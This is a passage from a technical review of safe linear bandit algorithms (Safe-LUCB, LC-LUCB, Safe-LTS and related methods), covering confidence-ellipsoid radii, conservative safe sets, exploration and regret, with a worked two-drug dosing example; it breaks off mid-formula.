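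Scheffé's method covers all actions, but only at a single time and only if past actions did not depend on the noise. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) notes that the chi-squared ellipsoid can lose its finite-sample guarantee when the standard regression assumptions do not hold. Collecting data adaptively can break these assumptions. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which least-squares estimates from adaptively chosen data have non-Gaussian errors or larger errors than usual.

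The next table compares the multipliers at 95 per cent confidence with R = 1. The last row gives only the noise term, without √λ·S, for evenly spread actions with L = λ = 1.

| What the guarantee covers | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One action chosen in advance | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| All actions at one fixed time | 2.45 | 4.28 |
| All actions at all times (value in round 1,000) | 4.29 | 7.22 |

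In ten dimensions, covering all actions instead of one multiplies the allowance by 2.6, and covering all times instead of one multiplies it by a further 1.7. Some of the second increase comes from looseness in the proof's bound, which holds for any sub-Gaussian noise and any way of choosing actions.

### Safety needs less than coverage

Coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary. In each round the learner plays one action xₜ, and it stays within the limit if

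aᵀxₜ ≤ âᵀxₜ + β·w(xₜ).

The ellipsoid guarantees this inequality for all actions, along with the matching inequality in the other direction, which limits how far the estimate can overstate a cost. Safety doesn't require the second inequality, because overstating a cost only reduces reward.

The radius can be smaller if it only has to protect against errors that make a treatment look safer than it is. For a rough calculation, suppose all doses are non-negative and V is diagonal. An error can then be dangerous only if the estimate is too low for at least one drug. Under the fixed-time Gaussian assumptions, protecting every possible treatment against such errors with 95 per cent probability requires a radius of 2.06 instead of 2.45 for two drugs, and 3.44 instead of 4.28 for ten. The larger radii therefore give a safety probability above 95 per cent. How far above depends on which actions the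 learner would play, which is one reason the general theory uses the two-sided ellipsoid.

For the reward vector, an algorithm can sometimes work without coverage. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, with the radius set to an arbitrary constant α > 0. They prove that regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the boundary of the action set is curved everywhere, with no flat faces or corners. In their simulations on a ball, regret grew roughly like √t even when the ellipsoid excluded the true vector in most rounds. But when the action set is a certain polygon and α is small enough, there is a fixed positive probability that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

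These results concern regret when the action set is known, so they do not justify shrinking the constraint ellipsoid. A reward ellipsoid that is too small reduces exploration, which may be acceptable, whereas too small a constraint ellipsoid lets the learner approve actions that exceed the limit. The ellipsoids for the two vectors can therefore have different radii, and some safe algorithms make the reward ellipsoid much larger than coverage requires.

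### When the assumptions are wrong

All of these guarantees depend on values of R and S that the user must supply. If R is too low, the ellipsoid is too small by a constant factor, and more data do not help because the ellipsoid and the typical error shrink together. If the noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, a fixed-time ellipsoid meant to contain the true parameter 95 per cent of the time does so 53 per cent of the time in two dimensions and 8 per cent in ten. The all-rounds radius has more slack, but not enough to make up for this error. With the baseline noise term of 7.22, a doubled standard deviation would put the noise outside the bound about 22 per cent of the time in round 1,000 alone, if the actions had followed a fixed plan.

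Known bounds on a reading, such as a yes-or-no side effect, give a safe value of R. Unbounded readings, such as blood concentrations, lack this safe value, and if extreme values are common enough, no finite R is valid. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* derives confidence sets for some kinds of noise that the 2011 result does not cover.

The 2011 proof also requires each reading's noise to have mean zero given the past. An instrument whose calibration drifts slowly would violate this, because one high reading would predict another. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) constructs an all-rounds ellipsoid for noise whose dependence fades over time. Most of the squared radius is proportional to the lag after which readings are treated as nearly independent, and another term covers the remaining dependence. If that lag is 25 rounds, the radius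 is roughly five times as large.

Setting S too low is most dangerous before the first reading, when S alone determines which actions are treated as safe. If the designers of the dosing trial believed that S = 0.5 was a valid bound, the starting rule would permit 0.8 units of either drug. At that dose drug two has a toxicity of 0.56, above the limit of 0.4. The danger declines as data accumulate, because the term √λ·S allows for the bias that the penalty introduces into the estimate, and that bias shrinks. In the trial, the penalty already shifts the estimate for drug two by a distance of only about 0.35 in the ellipsoid's measure, while the term allows for 1.

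A cost that isn't linear in the chosen features is harder to guard against. Suppose a single drug's toxicity is the square of the dose and the limit is 0.4. Half a unit has a toxicity of 0.25, so after thousands of patients on that dose the learner estimates toxicity at 0.5 per unit, with almost no uncertainty. It then approves a dose of nearly 0.8 units, which has a true toxicity of about 0.64. The ellipsoid accounts for noise and for the penalty, and both effects shrink with more data, but the error from the wrong model does not. Adding the squared dose as a feature would fix this example but add a dimension. Gaussian-process methods handle more general curves, though their users often set the radius by hand.

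### Tighter confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of sets, one per round, that all contain the true parameter with a stated probability. With the baseline values, the formula that Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 gives an ellipsoid radius of about 385, compared with 10.95 for the 2011 ellipsoids. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who introduced the 2011 ellipsoids, reported that these smaller sets cut regret by an order of magnitude in a two-dimensional simulation.

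Later work has found smaller gains. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, average over possible predictions of the readings, and they may revise the averaging weights for future rounds as data arrive. Their set contains the vectors that fit the past readings closely enough and have length at most S, so it is the overlap of two ellipsoids. An algorithm can compute the worst case over this set numerically, or use a slightly looser formula. With a suitable choice of weights, the formula has the same shape as before, âᵀx + β·w(x), with the radius

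β = √(R²·log(det V/λᵈ) + 2R²·log(1/δ) + λS²).

The noise and penalty terms now combine as the square root of the sum of their squares instead of being added directly. In the ten-dimensional baseline with evenly spread actions, this reduces the radius from 8.22 to 7.29, or from 17.22 to 12.33 when S = 10. In the dosing trial, the radius falls from 2.73 to 2.00, which raises the largest safe dose of drug one from 0.52 to 0.57 units and that of drug two from 0.23 to 0.29. The new radius is no harder to compute than the determinant form, so there is little reason to use the older one for safe learning.

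Flynn and colleagues tested both versions on random linear functions with up to 100 dimensions and 1,000 readings. The numerical version gave the narrowest bounds at every size, followed by the formula and then the 2011 bounds. They also used the bounds to tune a classifier on three datasets. Over 500 rounds, the numerical version's average test accuracy on the first dataset was 0.818, against 0.764 for the 2011 method. Its gains on the other two were 0.022 and 0.025. These experiments measured reward and had no safety constraint. The worst-case growth rate of regret is the same for both methods.

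The same paper's comparison with a Bayesian credible interval bears more directly on safety. The interval was slightly narrower than the paper's bounds when its prior was correct, but with a wrong prior it failed to contain the true function, whereas the paper's bounds only became wider.

*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) builds related sets from likelihood ratios. Before each reading, the method makes a probabilistic prediction from the earlier ones. It removes a candidate vector from the set once the data are 1/δ times as likely under these predictions as under the candidate. Again by Ville's inequality, the true vector is ever removed with probability at most δ. The paper unifies many earlier constructions under this principle and derives improved sets for linear regression and for problems in which most coefficients are zero.

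There is little room to shrink the ellipsoid further without extra assumptions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that the logarithm of the number of rounds cannot be removed from their bound in general, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lattimore that a continuous-time version of the bound cannot be improved when actions may depend on the past in any way. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) constructs an ellipsoid that is valid for all rounds at once and whose radius eventually grows only like the square root of log log t, when the mix of actions settles into a stable pattern.

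## How much of the feasible set is lost, and how it is regained

A radius large enough to keep the learner safe also rules out some feasible actions. We can measure this loss by taking an action x on the edge of the feasible set, where aᵀx = b, and scaling it down until the learner can be sure it is safe. The scaling factor is the fraction of the distance to the edge that the learner can safely go in that direction.

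This fraction is more informative than volume. A learner that can go 90 per cent of the way to the edge in every direction can still earn at least 90 per cent of the best reward, but in ten dimensions it keeps only 35 per cent of the volume.

### The shrinkage formula

Multiplying x by a number s between 0 and 1 multiplies its estimated cost and its width by s as well. If the scaled-down action is available, the learner accepts it when

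s·(âᵀx + β·w(x)) ≤ b.

If the ellipsoid contains a, the estimate overstates the cost of x by at most β·w(x), so âᵀx is at most b + β·w(x). The largest acceptable s is therefore at least

1 / (1 + 2β·w(x)/b).

The factor 2 appears because the estimate may already be too high by one full allowance, and the learner adds another. Amani and colleagues derive the same bound, with Bx in place of x, using an ellipsoid of radius 2β around the true vector. That ellipsoid contains the learner's, so every action that is safe for every vector in the larger ellipsoid is also in the conservative safe set.

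In the worked example, with â = (1, 0.5), a = (1.1, 0.6), b = 1 and β = 2, the feasible set extends to 1.667 units of drug two. That dose has a width of 0.333, so the formula guarantees that the learner keeps at least 43 per cent of it. The learner keeps 67 per cent because its estimate of drug two's toxicity, 0.5, is below the true value of 0.6. If the estimate had been 1.0, the highest for which the ellipse still contains the true values, the learner would have had to plan for a toxicity of 1.4 and could have given only 0.714 units, which is the guaranteed 43 per cent.

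The formula measures distance from the zero action, whose safety margin is the whole limit b. A learner that starts from another safe action x₀ has only the safety margin of x₀. Applying the same argument to mixtures of x₀ and x shows that the guaranteed fraction of the way from x₀ to x is m/(m + 2β·w(x)), where m is the safety margin of x₀ minus 2β·w(x₀). If x₀ is close to the limit, the learner's safe set therefore stays small until the widths are very small.

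### The example at other radii

The next table shows the effect of changing the radius while the estimate and the data stay fixed. The true vector is √1.25 ≈ 1.118 from the estimate, so the two smaller ellipses do not contain it.

| Radius β | Drug one alone | Drug two alone | Equal mixture, amount of each | Contains the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.952 | 1.667 | 0.620 | no |
| 1 | 0.909 | 1.429 | 0.580 | no |
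| 2 | 0.833 | 1.111 | 0.514 | yes |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.769 | 0.418 | yes |
| Feasible set | 0.909 | 1.667 | 0.588 | |

With β = 0.5, the learner approves 0.952 units of drug one, whose true toxicity of 1.048 exceeds the limit. The largest approved dose of drug two is exactly at the limit, and the equal mixture exceeds it by about 5 per cent.

A radius of 1 looks safe in all three columns but fails for a mixture of four parts drug one to one part drug two. The learner approves 0.809 units of drug one with 0.202 of drug two, and their combined toxicity of 1.011 exceeds the limit. An ellipse that misses the true vector can therefore look safe for each drug alone and still let the learner approve a mixture that is too toxic.

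At β = 4, the learner loses much more of the feasible dose range for drug two than for drug one. The conservative safe set covers about two thirds of the feasible set's area at β = 2 and about 43 per cent at β = 4.

The learner can regain this area by collecting more data. Only the product β·w(x) enters the inequality, so doubling β leaves the safe set unchanged if every width halves, which requires the entries of V to quadruple. In the example, β = 4 with diagonal entries of 400 and 100 gives the same set as β = 2 with 100 and 25. If each patient receives half a unit of one drug and λ = 1, this takes 1,992 patients instead of 492. Since the radius also grows slowly with the number of rounds, the learner actually needs slightly more than four times the data. A designer who doubles the noise bound R as a precaution needs nearly that much, because R multiplies most of the radius.

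### Exploring before optimising

More data helps only if it covers the right directions, and a learner that pursues reward may never collect such data. Amani and colleagues' Safe-LUCB therefore starts with a fixed number n of random actions from the starting set ‖Bx‖ ≤ b/S, which is known to be safe before any data is collected.

The random actions provide information about every direction, at a rate that depends on λ₋, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the random draws. If n is large enough, every eigenvalue of V is at least λ + λ₋n/2 with high probability. Every action of length at most L then has a width of at most L/√(λ + λ₋n/2), however far it lies from the actions the learner has tried.

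A small starting set makes this slow. If B is a rotation and the learner samples from the surface of the starting ball, λ₋ equals (b/S)²/d. With b = 0.4, S = 1 and two drugs, it is 0.08. Halving the limit b would cut λ₋ to 0.02, so the learner would need about four times as many random actions to reach the same widths.

After exploring, Safe-LUCB recomputes the ellipsoid and the conservative safe set in every round. It then finds the action in the set and the vector in the ellipsoid that together give the highest reward, and plays that action.

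### The regret of safety

The paper minimises a loss, but the argument reads more easily with rewards. Let θ̃ be the optimistic reward vector that Safe-LUCB chose along with xₜ. The regret in round t splits into two parts:

θᵀx\* − θᵀxₜ = (θᵀx\* − θ̃ᵀxₜ) + (θ̃ᵀxₜ − θᵀxₜ).

The part θ̃ᵀxₜ − θᵀxₜ is the amount by which the learner overestimated the reward of its action. It is at most 2β·w(xₜ), since both vectors lie in the ellipsoid. The squared widths of the played actions, each capped at 1, sum to at most 2d times a logarithm of T, so this part of the regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, as in ordinary linear bandits.

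Amani and colleagues call the other part, θᵀx\* − θ̃ᵀxₜ, the regret of safety. It is never positive when there is no unknown constraint, because x\* is available and the learner picks the action and parameter with the highest estimated reward. When x\* lies outside the conservative safe set, the learner can't pick it, and even its optimistic estimate may be lower than the best feasible reward, which would make this term positive.

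The shrinkage formula bounds the regret of safety. The safe set contains x\* scaled down by a factor s, so the learner's forecast is at least s times the reward of x\*. If rewards are at most 1, the regret of safety in that round is at most 1 − s, which is no more than 2β·w(x\*)/b. To keep this bound small, the learner needs a small width at x\*, an action it may never have been allowed to play. The exploration phase ensures that the width is small there by making all widths small.

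### Why the safety gap matters

The safety gap Δ = b − aᵀx\* is the slack that the best feasible action leaves. If Δ is positive, the learner can approve x\* before its allowance shrinks to zero, as soon as 2β·w(x\*) is at most Δ. From then on, the regret of safety is never positive.

For Safe-LUCB, a sufficient number of exploration rounds is

n = 8L²‖B‖²β²/(λ₋Δ²) − 2λ/λ₋,

where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B stretches a vector and β is the radius in the final round. (A minimum that does not depend on Δ applies as well.) Since β² grows like log T, so does n. The total regret is then of order √T, apart from logarithms, as it would be without a safety constraint. Amani and colleagues also note that intersecting each new ellipsoid with all earlier ones would make the required n independent of T, because an action that the learner has once approved would then stay approved.

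The required exploration grows only logarithmically with the total number of rounds, but the constant is large. Suppose B is a rotation, b = 0.4, d = 2, R = ½, δ = 0.05 and S = L = λ = 1. With a gap of 0.1, the formula gives 152,000 rounds of exploration out of a million, or 167,000 out of ten million. Doubling the gap to 0.2 divides either number by about four.

A positive gap is also less typical than it may seem. With a linear reward and a convex action set, it means that x\* is the best action in the whole action set, even without the limit. The √T result therefore covers problems in which the constraint doesn't change the best action, although the learner doesn't know this at the start. The gap is zero when the toxicity limit stops the dose from rising.

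When Δ = 0, no finite amount of exploration brings x\* safely into the set. After n rounds of exploration, each later round can add regret proportional to 1/√n, for a total of about T/√n, and the exploration itself adds about n. These two terms balance when n is of order T^(2/3), so the total regret is also of that order. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

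A learner that does not know the gap Δ must also assume the worst case, a gap of zero, and explore for about T^(2/3) rounds. But knowing the gap does not always shorten the exploration. In the numerical example with a million rounds, the schedule for a zero gap requires about 84,000 rounds of exploration, fewer than the 152,000 for a gap of 0.1. With ten million rounds, the zero-gap schedule requires 403,000, and knowing the gap is a clear advantage.

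Amani and colleagues propose a variant, GSLUCB, that estimates a lower bound on Δ as it explores and stops exploring after enough rounds for that bound. They give no separate regret analysis for GSLUCB, and because the bound is hard to compute in general, they implemented the algorithm only for a finite list of actions.

### Learning about costs without seeing them

Safe-LUCB receives only noisy measurements of the loss μᵀx and none of the cost μᵀBx, so playing an action many times reveals its loss but not necessarily its cost. For example, if B swaps the two entries of x, giving drug one measures μ₁, but its cost depends on μ₂.

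A learner that observes costs doesn't have this problem, because each action it plays reduces the uncertainty about that action's own cost. Later algorithms that reach √T regret without a separate exploration phase use these observations. They have more information than Safe-LUCB, so their better rate does not show that its T^(2/3) analysis was loose.

Amani and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional example of the harder problem for 100,000 rounds, comparing a version of the algorithm that explored for 1,054 rounds with one that skipped exploration. The version that explored had a safe set containing the best action from the start of the second phase. The other version's safe set still excluded that action after 50,000 rounds, and its regret was much worse.

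The parameters of this example imply that the best action had a cost of about −2.26, far below the limit of 0.9, yet the learner that did not explore failed to approve it. The largest entries of B are off the diagonal, as in the swap above, so the learner could infer little about an action's cost from playing it. This is a single, perhaps unusually difficult instance, but it shows that optimism alone does not always expand the set.

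A separate simulation used 15 actions in four dimensions and a positive gap, with results averaged over 20 random problems. GSLUCB's regret was close to that of a learner that knew the gap, and far lower than that of a learner that assumed a gap of zero. Both experiments used the enlarged diamond-shaped region described earlier instead of the ellipsoid.

Amani and colleagues also extend Safe-LUCB to available actions that change from round to round, as when each patient has different treatment options. The guarantee then requires a positive gap in every round, and the smallest gap determines how long the learner explores. If the best treatment for even one patient sits on the limit, the √T guarantee no longer holds.

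### Corners

A safe set can also have corners, where limits meet each other or the edge of the action set. In *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) study how much a cautious learner loses at these corners. In their model, each action produces a vector of responses, such as several blood values. The learner knows the region the responses must stay in, but not the matrix that turns actions into responses.

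Shrinking a set by a distance r keeps only the points whose surrounding ball of radius r lies inside the set. The set's "sharpness" is the greatest distance from any original point to the nearest remaining one. It is r for a disc and 1.41r for a square, because the square's corners lose more than its sides. The distance grows as a corner narrows, reaching 3.9r at 30 degrees and 11.5r at 10 degrees.

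For any polytope, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that sharpness is at most a constant times r. The constant is large when some constraints that could meet at a corner are nearly parallel. A similar bound holds for every closed, bounded convex set with an interior, and for some non-convex sets. The bound fails for a set with a cusp, such as the region between the curves y = x² and y = −x² to the right of where they touch. Shrinking this region by 0.01 removes everything within about 0.1 of the tip.

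The shrinkage formula also holds at sharp corners. Suppose the zero action lies inside a wedge, at distance h from each side. The narrower the wedge, the further its tip is from zero, and the further the tip moves when the wedge shrinks by r. But the tip always moves by the same fraction of its distance from zero, r/h. With a linear reward, the learner loses at most that fraction of the best reward. If the reward depends on hitting a precise target, the distance the tip moves matters.

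The action set can create a narrow corner even if the safety region has none, so the regret bound uses the responses that are both safe and achievable. Suppose a patient may receive at most one unit in total, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and the toxicity limit is 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ ≤ 1. The two edges meet at half a unit of each drug. Lowering the usable limit from 1 to 0.95 as a precaution moves the corner to a quarter of a unit of drug one and three quarters of a unit of drug two. The treatment changes greatly, but a linear reward of 1.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ falls only from 1 to 0.975.

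The algorithm follows the same plan as Safe-LUCB and has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, whenever the loss is proportional to r. To decide how long to explore, it needs a lower bound on the size of the largest ball that fits inside the set of safe and achievable responses. In a simulation with three polytopes that could each hold a ball of the same size, regret varied with the sharpness of the corners. Each result averaged only six runs, so the experiment supports the theory but does not test how closely the bound predicts regret.

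### Exploring once and then fixing the set

In online convex optimisation, the objective may change arbitrarily from round to round, as when electricity prices shift while grid limits stay the same. Regret is measured against the best single feasible action in hindsight. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that assuming a known positive safety gap makes little sense here, because nobody knows in advance where that action will lie.

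Their algorithm spends T^(2/3) rounds on exploration before it fixes its safe set. In these rounds it plays

(1 − γ)x₀ + γζ,

where x₀ is the known safe action and ζ is a random vector of length at most 1. If the safety margin is Δ₀ and no constraint vector is longer than S, the weight γ = Δ₀/S keeps every such mixture safe, because the random part can't raise any cost by more than the margin.

The regret has three sources. Exploration adds regret proportional to T^(2/3), and gradient descent inside the fixed set adds order √T. The difference between the fixed set and the feasible set adds about T divided by the square root of the exploration length, which is again T^(2/3) up to a logarithmic factor. The learner receives noisy readings of its costs, which the learner in Safe-LUCB does not.

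The theorem holds only if the run length T exceeds a minimum that depends heavily on the safety margin Δ₀. A smaller margin reduces the weight γ on the random vector and also requires a more accurate set. The minimum contains the cube of 1/(γΔ₀), and γ is proportional to Δ₀, so the minimum grows with the sixth power of 1/Δ₀. Halving the margin can therefore multiply the minimum run length by 64.

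Chaudhary and Kalathil tested the algorithm on a square feasible set over a million rounds, the first 10,000 of which were exploration. The conservative safe set stayed inside the square, while the set based on the least-squares estimate alone extended beyond it in places. Averaged over six runs, regret divided by t^(2/3) settled at about 20 for a linear objective, which corresponds to a total regret of about 200,000, and at about 4 for a quadratic one. The learner did not use the cost readings from the last 990,000 rounds to enlarge its set, which simplifies the analysis but wastes data.

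### When the safe set is empty

Under an upper limit on toxicity, the learner can always choose a zero dose if one is available, but a lower limit on performance may leave it with no option it knows to be safe. Suppose every treatment must be at least 80 per cent as effective as the standard one. With few data, the learner can't be sure that any treatment meets this limit, so the conservative safe set may be empty.

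*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) deals with this by mixing a known safe action with a random one. Its algorithm, SEGE, starts from a baseline whose expected reward is at least b₀ and must keep the reward above a lower threshold b. The difference b₀ − b limits how much the algorithm can explore. If the action set is a ball of radius 1, the weight on the random action may be up to (b₀ − b)/(2S).

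SEGE replaces the baseline in the mixture with the action that has the highest guaranteed reward once that guarantee is at least b₀. It plays the action with the highest estimated reward only if that action is certain enough to pass the threshold and the smallest eigenvalue of V has reached a constant times √T. The expected number of exploration rounds is of order √T, and the expected regret is of order √T·log T. The proof requires the action set to be an ellipsoid.

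In 250 simulated runs, SEGE never fell below the threshold, and its set of approved actions kept growing over 50,000 rounds. Khezeli and Bitar compared it with CLUCB, an algorithm that only has to keep its cumulative reward close to the baseline's. CLUCB fell below the per-round threshold early on, but its regret grew more slowly at first.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) needs only about log T rounds of mixing the baseline action with a random unit vector, and it allows any closed, bounded convex action set that contains the unit ball. Each action x must satisfy θᵀx ≥ (1 − α)r, where r is the baseline's reward and α is the fraction of it the learner may give up. If ‖θ‖ is at most S, a mixture with weight ρ on the random vector earns at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS, so it is safe when ρ is at most αr/(r + S). With r = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.2,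 the weight can be up to about 0.067.

Such a small weight makes learning slow. Information about untested directions grows with ρ², so 225 of these mixtures provide as much as one fully random action. The bound on the number of mixed rounds grows like 1/α⁴, so a learner allowed to lose 10 per cent of the baseline's reward instead of 20 could need 16 times as many mixed rounds.

The count can still be logarithmic in T because of the safety gap. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so its reward exceeds the threshold by at least αr. Requiring a fraction of the baseline's performance therefore guarantees a positive gap by itself, and the learner can compute a lower bound on the gap in advance. The algorithm keeps mixing until V is large enough to guarantee that the best action is in the safe set, which is the same condition that ends exploration in Safe-LUCB. Moradipari and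 colleagues extend the method to a constraint with its own unknown vector, but for this extension they assume that the best action scores at least as well on the constraint as the baseline does.

If the baseline's reward is unknown, the learner compares the lowest plausible reward of the new action with the highest plausible reward of the baseline. In the main term of the bound, this multiplies the number of mixed rounds by (2 − α)², which is 3.24 when α = 0.2.

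Moradipari and colleagues propose two algorithms, one that uses Thompson sampling and one, SCLUCB, that uses optimism. In simulations with α = 0.2, averaged over 100 random problems, both had steadier regret than SEGE, which relied more on the baseline in the early rounds. Moradipari and colleagues also state that a modified SCLUCB achieves regret of order √T·log T in the Safe-LUCB setting, where the constraint is an upper limit. If that result holds when the safety gap is zero, it answers a question Amani and colleagues left open, whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in that case.

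## Enlarging the reward ellipsoid so that learning continues

Safe-LUCB starts with an exploration phase that brings the best feasible action into the conservative safe set. Several later algorithms, which also observe costs, skip this phase. They choose actions for reward from the first round but inflate the possible reward of uncertain actions, so the learner keeps trying those actions and its safe set keeps growing.

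The standard optimistic rule picks the action with the highest value of

θ̂ᵀx + β·w(x),

where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of θ. This value is the highest reward that x has under any vector in the reward ellipsoid. The usual regret proof requires the chosen action's value to be at least θᵀx\*. When x\* lies outside the safe set, the highest value inside the set may fall short of this, and the shortfall is the regret of safety.

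### A learner that stops too early

The failure can be permanent. Suppose each patient receives one of two drugs, never a mixture. Both have a toxicity of 0.2 per unit and the limit is 0.1, so half a unit of either is feasible. Drug one has a reward of 0.6 per unit and drug two 0.8. All the estimates happen to be exactly right, but the learner still allows for an error of 0.01 per unit for drug one and 0.2 per unit for drug two. Each allowance applies to both reward and toxicity, because the two estimates share the matrix V.

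| | Drug one | Drug two |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the largest feasible dose | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Largest dose the learner can approve | 0.476 | 0.250 |
| Optimistic reward of that dose | 0.290 | 0.250 |

The learner gives drug one and so learns nothing about drug two. As long as the ellipsoids contain the true vectors, the optimistic reward of drug one cannot fall below 0.273, so the learner never returns to drug two and loses 0.1 per patient for the rest of the trial.

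Uncertainty normally makes an action more attractive to an optimistic learner. Here the allowance of 0.2 raises the possible reward of drug two by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1.0 per unit. But it also doubles the toxicity the learner has to plan for, which halves the dose.

The remedy is to multiply the reward allowance by an enlargement factor κ and pick the action in the safe set with the highest value of

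θ̂ᵀx + κβ·w(x).

With κ = 2, drug two's value rises to 0.300 and drug one's only to 0.295, so the learner switches to drug two. The enlargement does not affect safety, because the safe set depends only on the constraint ellipsoid, which keeps the radius β. Enlarging the constraint ellipsoid instead would be worse, because doubling its radius would cut the approved dose of drug two from 0.25 to 0.167 units.

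### How large the factor must be

Hutchinson and colleagues derive a factor that works for every problem in their setting. Suppose that no action is longer than 1 and that the learner can scale any action down. By the shrinkage formula, the safe set then contains s·x\* with s = 1/(1 + 2β·w(x\*)/b). The learner's choice has at least as high a value as s·x\*, and the estimate θ̂ understates the reward of x\* by at most β·w(x\*). The value of the choice is therefore at least

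s·(θᵀx\* + (κ − 1)β·w(x\*)).

For the proof to work, this must be no smaller than θᵀx\*. Dividing by s and subtracting θᵀx\* from both sides gives the condition

(κ − 1)β·w(x\*) ≥ θᵀx\* · 2β·w(x\*)/b.

The term β·w(x\*) cancels, which leaves κ ≥ 1 + 2θᵀx\*/b. The learner does not know the best reward θᵀx\*, but it knows an upper bound S_θ on the length of θ, and the best reward cannot exceed that. The choice

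κ = 1 + 2S_θ/b

is therefore always large enough. With S_θ = 1, κ is 3 when b = 1, 9 when b = 0.25 and 21 when b = 0.1.

This cancellation removes the need for a separate exploration phase. The width of x\* doesn't have to be small first, as it does in Safe-LUCB, because a large width shrinks the approved version of x\* but raises its exaggerated reward enough to compensate. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) rely on the same cancellation in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*. They point out that it spares them from bounding the smallest eigenvalue of V, which is hard when the learner pursues reward.

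The rest of the proof is short. The value of the chosen action xₜ exceeds its true reward by at most (1 + κ)β·w(xₜ), so this also bounds the regret in round t. Summing the widths as in an ordinary linear bandit gives

R_T ≤ (1 + κ)β√(2dT·log(1 + T/(λd))).

Without an unknown constraint, κ is 1 and the leading factor is 2. With S_θ = 1, the constraint therefore doubles the regret bound when b = 1 and multiplies it by five when b = 0.25. The bound grows as √T even when the safety gap is zero. This rate relies on cost readings, which Safe-LUCB lacks. However, Moradipari and colleagues note that their proof also covers a version of Safe-LUCB's problem in which the reward and the cost are the same function of the action, so each reward reading is also a cost reading.

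### What a cautious factor costs

In the two-drug example, the formula gives κ = 21, although κ = 2 is enough to make the learner switch. κ must be 4 for the optimistic reward of drug two to reach the true optimum of 0.40. Allowing for errors in the estimates raises this to 9, and replacing the best reward of 0.4 with the bound S_θ = 1 raises it to 21.

A factor that is too large makes the learner slow to abandon bad actions. Suppose instead that drug two's reward is 0.4 per unit, which makes it the worse drug, and that the learner knows everything about drug one. With κ = 4, the learner stops giving drug two as soon as its allowance falls below the present value of 0.2 per unit. With κ = 21, the allowance must fall to 0.011, which requires 324 times as much information about drug two if β stays the same.

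### Starting from another safe action

The derivation above scales x\* towards the zero action. Pacchiano and colleagues allow any known safe action x₀ and assume that the learner knows its reward r₀ and cost c₀. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, requires the action set to contain the line segment from x₀ to every other action. If the options are unrelated treatments with nothing in between, playing x₀ gives no information about the others, and the learner can't try one of them without risking a violation.

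Because it knows c₀, LC-LUCB estimates the constraint vector only in the directions perpendicular to x₀. Let u be the allowance for the part of x\*'s cost that remains uncertain, and let γx\* + (1 − γ)x₀ be the mixture closest to x\* that the learner can approve. Then γ is at least

(b − c₀) / (b − c₀ + 2u).

Compared with x\*, the mixture loses (1 − γ)(θᵀx\* − r₀) in reward, while the enlarged ellipsoid adds at least γ(κ − 1)u to its optimistic value. The gain covers the loss if κ is at least 1 + 2(θᵀx\* − r₀)/(b − c₀). Pacchiano and colleagues assume that rewards are at most 1, so they set

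κ = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(b − c₀).

When x₀ is the zero action, this is the earlier formula for S_θ = 1. The denominator b − c₀ is the safety margin, which the paper calls the safety gap.

The ratio (1 − r₀)/(b − c₀) measures how expensive caution is. Whenever the learner is unsure about a cost, it has to retreat some way towards x₀. It retreats further if the safety margin is small, and each step back costs more if x₀ has a low reward. A safe action with reward 0.5 and a margin of 0.05 gives κ = 21. With the same margin but a reward of 0.95, κ is only 3. A company whose current strategy is already close to the best possible can therefore afford a thin margin. (One sentence in the paper describes smaller ratios as harder, but the regret bound grows with the ratio.)

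The formula also shows why Pacchiano and colleagues enlarge only the reward ellipsoid. If the learner multiplies the constraint radius by α, the 2 in the formula becomes 1 + α. When the ratio is 1, doubling the constraint radius raises the required κ from 3 to 4 and also shrinks the safe set. With several limits, the smallest safety margin replaces b − c₀.

If r₀ and c₀ are unknown, LC-LUCB first plays x₀ until it has cautious estimates of both 1 − r₀ and the margin. The regret from this phase grows only logarithmically with T, but in the worst case it also grows with the inverse square of the margin.

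A matching lower bound would show that no algorithm can avoid the factor. The bound that Pacchiano and colleagues prove is weaker. For long enough runs, every algorithm has a regret of at least

max(d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(b − c₀)²))

on some problem. With d = 10, a million rounds, r₀ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, the first term is 169 and the second 238, so the small margin does make the problem harder. But the second term doesn't grow with T, whereas the upper bound multiplies √T by κ, which is 101 here. A better algorithm might therefore pay for a thin margin once instead of throughout the run. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square in the second term is necessary.

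### Wider noise instead of a larger ellipsoid

Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic value with a random draw. In Safe-LTS, the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, the learner draws a random vector η in each round, forms the perturbed reward vector

θ̃ = θ̂ + βV^−½η,

and plays the action in the conservative safe set with the highest reward under θ̃. Since the perturbation is large in directions with little data, the learner sometimes overrates poorly tested actions and tries them.

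The ordinary version of the algorithm, without an unknown constraint, needs η to extend at least a distance 1 in any given direction with some fixed probability. This makes the draw optimistic often enough for the regret proof. In the safe version, x\* may be unavailable, and its approved version is shorter. Moradipari and colleagues therefore require a distance of

1 + 2LS/b,

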